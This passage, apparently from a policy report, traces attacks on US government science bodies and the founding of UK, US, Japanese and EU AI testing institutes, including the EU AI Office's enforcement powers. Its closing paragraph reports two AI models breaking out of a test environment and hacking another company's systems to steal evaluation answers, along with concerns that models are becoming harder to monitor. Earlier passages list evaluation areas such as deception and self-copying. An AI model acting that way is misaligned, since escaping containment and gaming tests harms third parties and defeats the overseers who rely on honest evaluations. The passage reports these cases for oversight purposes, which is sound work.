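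John Eisenberg became AHCPR administrator in 1997 and also served as the health secretary's senior adviser on quality. This gave the agency a safer subject, because few people object to better quality and every hospital wants help avoiding mistakes. In 1999 Congress passed a law, sponsored in the Senate by the Republican heart surgeon Bill Frist, that renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The law dropped "Policy" from the name and barred the agency from imposing national standards of clinical practice. By fiscal 2001 its budget was about $270 million, far more than before the back-pain dispute.

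House Republicans tried to abolish the agency again in 2012 and 2015. In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced he would merge it with the department's planning and evaluation office into a new Office of Strategy. In April the department laid off many of the agency's roughly 300 employees. Congress had not changed the agency's statute, and that summer Senate appropriators voted to keep funding it under its own name. The department could remove staff even when the agency had a statute and an appropriation.

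### Firearm research at the CDC's injury center

The CDC set up its National Center for Injury Prevention and Control in 1992 to run research that Congress had authorized in general terms. Most of the center's work concerned uncontroversial dangers such as falls and car crashes, but it also spent about $2.6 million a year on firearm injuries.

The CDC had helped to pay for a study that Arthur Kellermann and colleagues published in 1993, *Gun Ownership as a Risk Factor for Homicide in the Home*. They compared 388 people killed at home in three American counties, each with a neighbor of the same sex, race and age range. After adjusting for differences such as illegal drug use and previous violence in the home, they found that households with guns had about 2.7 times the odds of a homicide. Critics answered that people who feel threatened may buy guns for protection, so danger could lead to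 gun ownership as well as result from it. Kellermann's team had measured some sources of danger, but a study of this kind cannot rule out the others.

The National Rifle Association, a gun owners' lobby, accused the center of promoting gun control and wanted Congress to close it. The association's allies quoted the center's director, Mark Rosenberg, who had compared changing attitudes to guns with changing attitudes to cigarettes. The center's supporters replied that injuries deserve study whatever their cause, and that most of the center's work was not about guns.

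In 1996 Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, led an effort to take $2.6 million from the center, the same amount it had spent on firearm research the year before. Congress later restored the money but reserved it for traumatic brain injury. It also added a rider (a condition attached to a spending bill) that barred the center from using its injury money "to advocate or promote gun control".

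The rider did not ban research, but nobody could be sure which findings would count as advocacy. If an official guessed wrong, Congress could punish the whole center, including the staff who worked on falls and burns, so funding no firearm studies was safer. Researchers who depended on grants moved to other subjects, and fewer students trained in the field. The campaign group Mayors Against Illegal Guns estimated in *Access Denied* (2013) that the CDC's spending on firearm injury prevention had fallen by 96 percent, to about $100,000 a year.

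In *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death* (2017), David Stark and Nigam Shah compared US federal research funding across causes of death. Gun violence received 1.6 percent of the funding expected from its death toll. Their estimate covers all federal funders over 12 years, so it cannot separate the rider's effect from other reasons for neglecting the subject, but a gap that large is hard to explain without politics.

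Congress extended the rider to the rest of the health department from fiscal 2012, after the National Institutes of Health had also funded gun research. In 2013 President Obama directed the CDC to resume its studies, but Congress provided no money for them. By then Dickey had changed his mind and joined Rosenberg in calling for more research. In 2018 Congress stated in a report that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence. For fiscal 2020 it kept the rider in force but gave the CDC and the National Institutes of Health $12.5 million each for this research.

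So the subject had gone largely unfunded for more than 20 years, although no law banned studying it. The new money restarted grants fairly quickly but could not replace the researchers who had left the field or never entered it. By 2025 the center was under threat again. The health department laid off many of its violence-prevention staff, and the president's budget proposed eliminating the center.

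### What separated the four outcomes

| Body | Legal basis | Before the attack | After it | Main opponents | Work that continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Statute, 1972 | $22 million; 190 employees | No money or staff; statute still in force | Republican appropriators | About one assessment a year at another agency from 2002 |
| National Biological Survey | Secretary's order, 1993 | $170 million; 1,950 employees | 15 percent less money in the 1995 plan; almost 1,600 employees moved | Property-rights groups and western conservatives | Most of the research |
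| Agency for Health Care Policy and Research | Statute, 1989 | About $160 million | About $125 million | Back surgeons | Research and evidence reviews, without guidelines |
| CDC injury center | General health statutes; CDC decision, 1992 | $2.6 million a year for firearm research | About $100,000 a year by 2012 | National Rifle Association | Research on other injuries |

Having its own statute did not determine whether a body survived. The only one to close completely had a detailed statute, a board drawn from both parties and a director with a term of up to six years. The Biological Survey had only a secretary's order, yet most of its staff kept working. Later attempts to write the US center into law would therefore protect it less than they might seem to, unless they also brought steady funding.

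The kind of opposition probably mattered more. Back surgeons and gun owners' groups objected to particular findings, and once those findings stopped, they had much less reason to attack the rest of each body's work. Opponents of the Biological Survey disliked what its research might lead to, but other people wanted the research, and Regula could announce that the Survey was abolished while keeping most of it. The Office of Technology Assessment had offended relatively few people. Congress closed it to show that it could cut its own budget, and no concession about the office's subjects or methods would have served that purpose.

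Broad remits protected the health agency and the injury center, because each could give up one activity and keep several others. The Office of Technology Assessment had the broadest remit of all, but this did not protect it. A broad remit seems to help when different groups depend on different parts of it, whereas the office served only Congress, which could get advice elsewhere.

In the firearm case, the center kept its name, host and general remit, so the change showed only in its grants and publications.

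### What statistical studies say about agency deaths

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, Herbert Kaufman (1976) identified 175 organizations in the American executive branch in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85 percent, still existed in 1973. This finding helped give government agencies a reputation for permanence. His method could not detect organizations created after 1923 and abolished before 1973, and short-lived agencies are the most likely to be missed this way.

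David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) covered the same period as his 2004 study and reported that 62 percent of agencies had ended. Lewis used event-history analysis, which estimates the chance that an agency still running at a given age will end in the next period, and how that chance varies with its design and political surroundings. The method can include agencies that were still running in 1997, because they are known to have survived at least that long. Turnover also raised the risk here, most of all when an agency's opponents held power.

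The 1995 cases fit that finding only in part. Lewis considered changes of president as well as of Congress, but here only Congress changed hands. A hostile president can also do things that Congress can't, as the health department's layoffs in 2025 showed.

Daniel Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, modeled how an agency's risk of termination changes with its age. Politicians in the model are unsure how good a new agency is and learn mainly from its failures, which are rare and follow a random (Poisson) process. Their opinion of the agency falls with each failure and improves with each year that passes without one. Because abolishing an agency has a cost, they wait for enough evidence before they act. The risk of termination therefore starts low, rises over the first years as the failures of weak agencies accumulate, and falls again as the survivors build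 up a good record. Budget pressure raises the risk because it makes a doubtful agency more expensive to keep. Carpenter and Lewis found this rise and fall in the records of postwar agencies.

On age alone, the Office of Technology Assessment should have been the safest of the four, because it was more than 20 years old and the others were between one and five. One closure does not refute a statistical tendency, and Lewis did not study congressional offices. But the closure does show the weakness of a model in which politicians close agencies because they have learned that the agencies perform badly, since Packard praised the office's work and still closed it.

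The effect of legal basis is harder to isolate. Lewis linked protection from presidential control to longer survival, and Congress usually provides that protection by statute. But Congress may do so mainly for agencies that already have strong support, so an agency could last because of that support rather than the statute. Mergers also complicate the count of which agencies survived, because almost 1,600 of the Biological Survey's staff kept their jobs after it ended.

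The four cases are a much weaker basis for generalization. These bodies are well known because they were attacked, and a fair sample would include the science bodies that the new Congress left alone. All four also faced the same Congress in the same two years, so their cases are closer to one event than to four independent ones. In Britain, a government with a majority normally controls both the law and the budget, so there is no equivalent of an authorized office that the legislature refuses to fund against the executive's wishes. None of the four bodies tested companies' products before release, so none depended on a company's permission to do its work.

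## The founding mandates in Britain and America, 2023 to 2024

Britain and the United States both set up their AI testing bodies without first passing a law. British ministers built the UK institute out of a taskforce whose purpose they changed several times in seven months. The Commerce Department announced the US center two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and the center took its tasks from that order.

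### From promoting AI to testing it

On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce was to build Britain's "sovereign" capability in the technology and bring it into public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The government presented safety mostly as a way to make businesses and the public confident enough to adopt AI.

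In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on AI, to chair the taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research as a key focus for the months before an international summit that autumn. Ministers wanted Hogarth to have the same freedom to make quick decisions that the Vaccine Taskforce had during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI companies had already promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models.

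The British government renamed its AI taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023. Ministers told Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk from the most advanced systems. In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), its chair, Ian Hogarth, called it "a start-up inside government" and said the whole department had employed one frontier AI researcher when he arrived in June. Eleven weeks later, his researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience. By the end of October, Hogarth (2023) put the total at 150 years. Combined experience is a flattering measure because it doesn't show how many people were available to run tests.

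On 2 November, at the end of the summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The institute kept the research and evaluations, while the work on public services and national capability stayed with policy officials in the department. The body no longer did either of the two jobs that ministers had announced in April, and each change had required only an announcement.

### What the founding paper asked for

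The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) to Parliament, which did not have to approve it. The founding paper gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. The institute would evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Its first evaluations would probably cover four areas.

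| Risk area | What evaluators would look for |
|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Help with cybercrime, biological or chemical weapons, persuasion or large disinformation campaigns |
| Societal impacts | Psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, bias, discrimination and damage to democracy |
| System safety and security | Ways around a model's safeguards, and poor protection of the model itself |
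| Loss of control | Ability to deceive operators, copy itself or adapt when people intervene |

The paper defined AI safety broadly, to include physical, psychological, social and economic harm. It defined AI security much more narrowly, as the protection of AI systems against attack or theft. Under these definitions, a model that helped a criminal break into a bank would be a safety problem.

Ministers and their advisers repeated the broad definition in public. A week before the launch, Sunak promised in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. On 8 November, MPs asked Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in preparing the summit, whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk. He said he thought it was, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence*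 (2023).

The institute's powers were much narrower than its subject matter. It was "not a regulator", would take no responsibility for release decisions, and would not certify any system as safe. The last limit had a technical reason, because evaluators can underestimate what a model can do, so a test that finds no dangerous capability is weak evidence that the model has none. But the limits also meant that a developer could release a model even if the institute found a dangerous capability in it.

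In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Sunak's office announced that the institute put the taskforce on a "permanent footing". Under the founding paper, however, the government would maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade only if the institute could show it still needed that much. Any later government could decide that the institute no longer needed that amount.

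### Executive Order 14110 and the US center

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it with another order. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023.

Biden gave the commerce secretary 270 days to have NIST write guidelines for developing safe AI and start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST was also to write procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and help provide places to do it. These instructions do not mention a safety institute. Biden mostly asked NIST to tell others how to test, and he separately ordered the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating nuclear,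 biological and chemical threats, so American AI testing was split between two departments from the start.

The order did compel companies to report on their most powerful models, using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) and the results of their own red-teaming. Until officials set a better threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about 12 days. These rules did not require companies to hand over models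 for the government to test.

On 1 November the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) describes the institute as set up at Biden's direction to support the department's duties under the order. Its role went beyond the order's instructions to NIST, because it would lead the government's work on evaluating the most advanced models. It would also help develop standards for testing and for authenticating AI-generated content. Raimondo was in Britain for the Bletchley Park summit, and Donelan later told MPs that the timing was no coincidence.

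Early in 2024 Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). In May the center published its vision, mission and strategic goals. The document starts from two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that "AI safety depends on science". The center's goals were to advance that science, spread good practice and support other organizations working on AI safety.

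The center's authority came from Biden's order, which gave duties to the commerce secretary. The secretary assigned them to NIST, which ran the center. NIST has its own statute, so a new president could not abolish it by executive order, but no law required it to keep an AI safety unit. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the notes to the U.S. Code at CounselStack. Another order that month directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The center still existed, but the order that explained its purpose was no longer in force. The companies' reporting duty also ended, although Congress had not changed the Defense Production Act.

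### A ministry and a standards laboratory

The UK institute was part of a government department. The department's top civil servant was responsible for the institute's spending, and ministers answered for it in Parliament. This position gave it powerful connections. Its first director, Ollie Ilott, came from Sunak's private office, and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on its advisory board. It also had priority access to a new public supercomputer in Bristol. A small unit further from Downing Street would have struggled to get all of this in its first few months.

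Closeness to ministers had drawbacks. As chair of the taskforce, Hogarth had reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. By May 2024 the institute reported to the technology secretary, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer by the minister Camrose (2024). The technology secretary was therefore responsible for promoting AI, deciding how to regulate it and overseeing the people who tested it. Camrose also said the institute would publish findings where "appropriate", after considering commercial secrets and national security.

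MPs also worried about the independence of the institute's staff. At a hearing on 13 December 2023, Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, asked whether the department would publish the outside interests of the institute's leaders. Sarah Munby, the department's top civil servant, replied that it would follow its usual practice and defended its checks. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Hogarth was unpaid and had agreed to sell his holdings in relevant companies at the value they had when he was appointed. Donelan argued that anyone who understood frontier AI would inevitably have some conflicts. She was probably right, but MPs had to rely on the department's assurance that it had dealt with them.

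NIST offered a different kind of protection, because companies already used its measurements and helped write its standards, and it had no power to punish them. If the center could make AI testing more like calibration, developers would have good reason to want it. Being inside NIST also made it less exposed to a minister's daily concerns than the British body was. But the center had far less money and depended on Congress for more. Its tests of individual models could also make enemies, as the Bureau of Standards' battery tests had, and AI developers could refuse to provide their models.

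Without a statute, even the department that houses a testing body can change. The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, is currently part of the Cabinet Office.

### Access by agreement

Sunak tried to secure access mainly through an agreement at Bletchley Park. Clifford told MPs that nine leading developers had promised to work with governments on testing their next models before release. The G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia took part. China signed the summit's general declaration but did not join this agreement, partly because Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets.

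Clifford gave two reasons why companies should not test alone. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had few serious rivals, but by late 2023 every extra month would lose it customers. Companies also lacked the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats that realistic tests need. He thought governments should at least be able to test a model in every form that the public would get. For a chatbot, this meant a chat window. If a developer planned to release the whole model or let customers retrain it, evaluators needed the same access. The UK institute had also negotiated "logging-free access", so that its questions would not end up in future versions of a model.

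By early 2024 the AI Safety Institute had begun pre-deployment testing, but some companies may have been less willing than others to take part. In May a committee of MPs expressed "major concern" that the institute could not get developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. The evidence was thin, since the committee was responding to what Wired-Gov described as "suggestions" that the institute could not access some developers' models. Outsiders could not check, because the agreement had no public system for recording what each company had provided.

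On 29 August 2024 the US center announced separate memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, which would give it access to "major new models" before and after their release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the center would also do joint research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and would work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements.

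Sixteen companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, but the new agreements went further by letting government staff examine the models themselves, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Before the agreements, the center had relied partly on British work. The UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the Americans. The first joint test reports came out later that year.

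The agreements were not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (Nextgov/FCW, 2024) reports that NIST also refused to release the texts, citing "commercial sensitivities". NIST's public announcement did not specify how many days or weeks of access the center would get, what made a model "major", whether testers could work with the safeguards switched off, whether a company had to fix what they found, or who could publish the results. The texts may have settled some of these points, but the center could not have taken a company to court for backing out.

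The companies still had reasons to cooperate. Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, said that the center's expertise would help the company find and reduce risks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted testing to happen "at a national level", and one federal tester is easier for companies to deal with than several state regulators. These interests did not depend on Biden's order, which may be why the agreements outlasted it. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described them as "renegotiated" to fit the new administration's instructions, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that both were still in effect.

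### Broad remits and small teams

After nearly a year, the UK's AI Safety Institute had just over 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report*. They had to cover all four risk areas and basic research. The US center was smaller, and its tasks included both model evaluation and standards for AI-generated content.

The British taskforce filled some of the gaps with partners. ARC Evals, a nonprofit, had already tested whether models could copy themselves and operate without human help. Trail of Bits, a security company, worked on cyber risks. For social evaluations, the taskforce borrowed the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies ways to give the public a say over technology. By late October the taskforce had 11 partners. Hogarth summarized their fields as biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behavior, without mentioning bias or misinformation.

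The access agreements also favored testing for extreme risks over social harms. At Bletchley, companies had agreed to tests for the most extreme risks, so the institute had a weaker claim to early access if it wanted to study discrimination. Social harms are also harder to test for in advance. An evaluator can count how often a model breaks into a practice network, but whether a model's biases hurt job applicants depends on which employers use it and how. The founding paper acknowledged this and proposed using usage data and incident reports, but developers held most of the usage data and the institute had no power to demand it.

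A wide remit still had advantages. It let the institute take up new subjects when the evidence warranted it, and it gave people who cared about bias or democracy a reason to support a body whose other interests they might have found far-fetched. But it risked disappointing them, and a later minister can easily remove a subject that has few testers.

### Why ministers did not wait for a law

In arguing for testing before legislating, Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don’t yet fully understand". Government testers would supply the missing knowledge, and laws could follow. He also wanted a general presumption in favor of innovation. Clifford added that developers were about to release models that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, and that nobody could predict what those models would be able to do.

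In December, Donelan said that the next models would arrive within six months, while a British law took about a year on average. She said her institute could already test models, whereas people in Brussels had told her that the EU's AI Office would need two or three years to become fully functional. Biden's order also cited the speed of AI progress as a reason for the United States to act, and it gave officials deadlines of 90 days for company reporting and 270 days for NIST's guidelines.

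The committee's Conservative chair, Greg Clark, was unconvinced. In March 2023 the government had said it expected to legislate to require existing regulators to consider its AI principles, and Clark asked why it could not do this with a single-clause bill. Donelan replied that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that one aspect of AI, and that every country would have to pass a broader law eventually. Clark's bill would not have given the institute any power over developers. But Donelan's timetable only explains why the institute should start work before a law passed. Parliament could have debated a bill during the testing, and a law that came too late for the next models would still have been in time for later ones.

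Other critics rejected Sunak's premise. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called it "overly bleak" in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), because researchers had spent years studying how AI works and what social and ethical risks it brings. His reply is strong for harms such as discrimination, which existing systems were already causing, but weaker for the ability to design a weapon or escape human control, for which tests were still at an early stage. Another contributor to the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023) argued more narrowly that regulation might become necessary if companies refused to share their data.

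Graham Stringer, a Labour member of the committee, told Donelan that academics at Harvard feared the small group of people who ran the technology companies and their "scant regard for democracy". Donelan disagreed and pointed to the companies' voluntary promise at Bletchley. The promise was some evidence of good faith, but the companies had given up little so far, since no test result could stop a release.

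Requiring access by law would have had problems too. Most leading developers were American, so a British law would have depended on their wanting to do business in Britain. Companies might also have given evaluators only what the law required, when the institute wanted engineers' help and versions of models that the public never sees. But a law could have guaranteed basic access and left the rest to negotiation.

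The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) on 28 May 2024, after Sunak had called a general election. The MPs praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team and urged the next government to let the institute keep hiring. An AI bill introduced the previous winter could easily have run out of time when Parliament closed for the election. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2024 to give the US center a basis in statute, but none became law before Biden left office.

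## How other governments defined the task, 2024 to 2026

By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues had counted seven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or something close to one. They called Britain, the United States and Japan the "first wave", because the process that led to the Bletchley Park summit had heavily influenced all three bodies. The EU's AI Office dated from the same period but had far more power. Singapore and Canada seemed to be following the first wave, though neither had published enough to confirm this. France put more weight on innovation, and Araujo and colleagues wondered whether it would start a second wave that appealed more to developing countries. They left out the Chinese AI Safety Network because the Chinese government seemed to have little to do with it.

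### The first wave, two years on

Araujo and colleagues thought the first-wave design had practical advantages. A small team of specialists could keep up with new models more easily than a large bureaucracy could, and leaving regulation to other agencies kept the team out of many political fights. The team still had some leverage, because a company that refused to share its models could expect governments to consider stricter rules.

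This description still partly fits, since none of the three bodies can yet force a developer to hand over a model. The focus on safety has lasted less well. The British and American bodies both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and the US center has taken on work besides testing, although Araujo and colleagues thought that general responsibility for AI would be incompatible with the design.

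The second wave has partly arrived. France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and India named the next one the AI Impact Summit. But the founding countries changed their emphasis too, so the change doesn't distinguish early institutes from late ones.

A new institute also adds less if it runs the same general tests on the same few models as the others. Araujo and colleagues suggested that countries specialize. Japan, which is important to the semiconductor industry, could work on the governance of computing power, Canada could concentrate on research, and the EU could keep regulating. The EU has kept regulating, but Japan has moved closer to general evaluation.

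Governments outside the first wave took different approaches. Singapore gave the role to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre, while Canada budgeted for a new institute. South Korea set up a research institute, and its general AI law, the AI Basic Act, came into force in January 2026. Australia helped found the international network of institutes. India was not a member of the network in December 2025, and its debate in 2024 was mostly about what AI could do for health, education and farming.

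| Body | Origin and host | Main work | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Prime minister's instruction, December 2023; inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Evaluation methods, guides and coordination | About 30 staff in late 2025, with a plan to double them |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | Existing body, which took on the role in 2024 | Research | $37 million in 2022 to set up the original center |
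| Canada's institute | Government budget, April 2024 | Evaluations | C$50 million |
| France's AI Evaluation Center | Government body | Research, innovation and evaluations | Unclear in 2024 |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, January 2024, then the AI Act; part of the European Commission | Regulation, evaluations and support for innovation | €46.5 million to set up; 145 staff in July 2026 |

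### Japan's coordinating secretariat

Japan's institute is a small secretariat that serves much of the government. The Cabinet Office lists 13 participating ministries and agencies, from the police and the defense ministry to the agriculture ministry, along with five research and technology bodies. The institute's tasks are to study standards for safety evaluation, work out how to carry out the evaluations, and cooperate with foreign counterparts. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group SOMPO Holdings.

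At first Japan's institute said it would not do its own research and development. It planned to use evaluations from partners abroad, and it published guides on what to evaluate and how to red-team a model. It also published a "crosswalk" that matches each part of Japan's AI guidelines for business to the closest part of NIST's risk management framework, so a company that follows the Japanese guidelines can see how much of the American framework it meets. This kind of work needs no access to unreleased models, so developers have little reason to resist it and no way to stop it. It also gives the Japanese government little independent knowledge of what the newest models can do.

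The Cabinet Office acknowledged that the institute had far less money and far fewer staff than its British and American counterparts. In December 2025 the government drafted a plan to double the staff of about 30 "immediately", according to The Legal Wire. The institute would also help develop a system for evaluating AI safety. Japan's AI Promotion Act, which created a strategic headquarters under the prime minister, had come fully into force in September. The cabinet adopted its first national plan under the law on 23 December. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* describes this plan as a strategy for speeding up the use of AI while keeping it trustworthy, rather than a regulatory code.

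The institute was therefore due to grow as part of a policy of promoting AI. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes a national strategy that balances innovation against risk management and groups safety and security with misinformation and intellectual property. Even if the government doubles the institute's staff to about 60, that is a broad range of subjects for it to cover. The institute has kept its name, but its work has broadened too, as the OECD now describes it as building safety benchmarks and conducting model evaluation studies.

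### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU AI Office is the clearest alternative to the first-wave design because it both tests models and enforces the law. The AI Act's definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, makes the Office a function of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and treats any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. Because the Office is not a separate agency, its staff have the Commission's full legal authority, but they also work for politicians who have trade and industrial policy to consider.

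The Act's rules for general-purpose models have two tiers. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. This list is closer to the UK institute's founding remit than to the US center's current one, which leaves out loss of control.

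These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now go through several steps:

1. It asks a provider for information and documents.
2. It evaluates the model itself, after consulting the European AI Board, either to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to run the tests, and it can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.
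3. It orders the provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk.
4. It fines the provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act, but has to prove its compliance another way, which will probably take more work.

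Araujo and colleagues saw arguments for and against combining testing with regulation. Having the same people write rules, enforce them and test models should make the rules technically better and give outside experts a clearer way to contribute. But engineers may say less to a tester whose colleagues can fine their employer. The Commission seems aware of this risk, since one of its officials promised Soares a "constructive dialogue" with companies.

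In the months before August 2026, when the Office still lacked enforcement powers, it and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Office was in a worse position than the first-wave institutes in one respect, because companies had to assume that whatever they showed it might later be used as evidence.

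### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act. The European Parliament approved a revised version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law came into force on 27 July, six days before the Office's enforcement powers began.

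The best-known change delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes some systems for biometric identification. The rules had been due to start in August 2026. Most will now start in December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products in August 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

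The Omnibus did not amend the articles that set out the Office's powers over general-purpose models, which cover information requests, model evaluations, corrective measures and fines for model providers. While the bill was under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the delay would not directly affect these powers.

The Omnibus also gave the Office more to do. The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a product, such as a chatbot, built on a model. The Office now has exclusive responsibility for most systems whose maker, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep responsibility for some sensitive areas, including policing, border control, finance and the courts.

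For these systems, the Office's officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, according to the full text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They can order a company to explain its system and keep relevant data. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover. It can also accept a company's promises and make them legally binding. A frontier developer that sells its own chatbot in Europe is subject to one set of powers for the model and another for the product.

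Two further provisions address problems that the first-wave bodies have had. The Office must publish its decisions on binding promises and violations, including the companies' names and any penalties, while respecting legitimate confidentiality. A company therefore cannot prevent publication altogether by making secrecy a condition of access. The Office is also responsible for testing certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. Accredited private bodies will do the testing on its behalf, and providers will pay for it. This legal requirement for pre-deployment testing does not cover frontier models as such, and the rules the systems will be tested against do not yet apply.

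A law meant to lighten regulation also broadened the remit of the EU's main AI regulator. The broader remit can itself lighten the burden on companies, because a company with one supervisor in Brussels avoids conflicting demands from 27 national supervisors.

### A large remit and a small staff

The Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it does not guarantee any money. Supporters can still quote the clause in budget negotiations.

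In July 2026 the Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to Soares. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had warned that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, so it may have set the figure high, but a few dozen people is a small number to examine every major developer for five kinds of large-scale risk.

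The Office used its new powers quickly. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models might pose systemic risks. Mätzler, who represents model providers in dealings with the Office, had found it very cooperative until then. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

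In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their own evaluation. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

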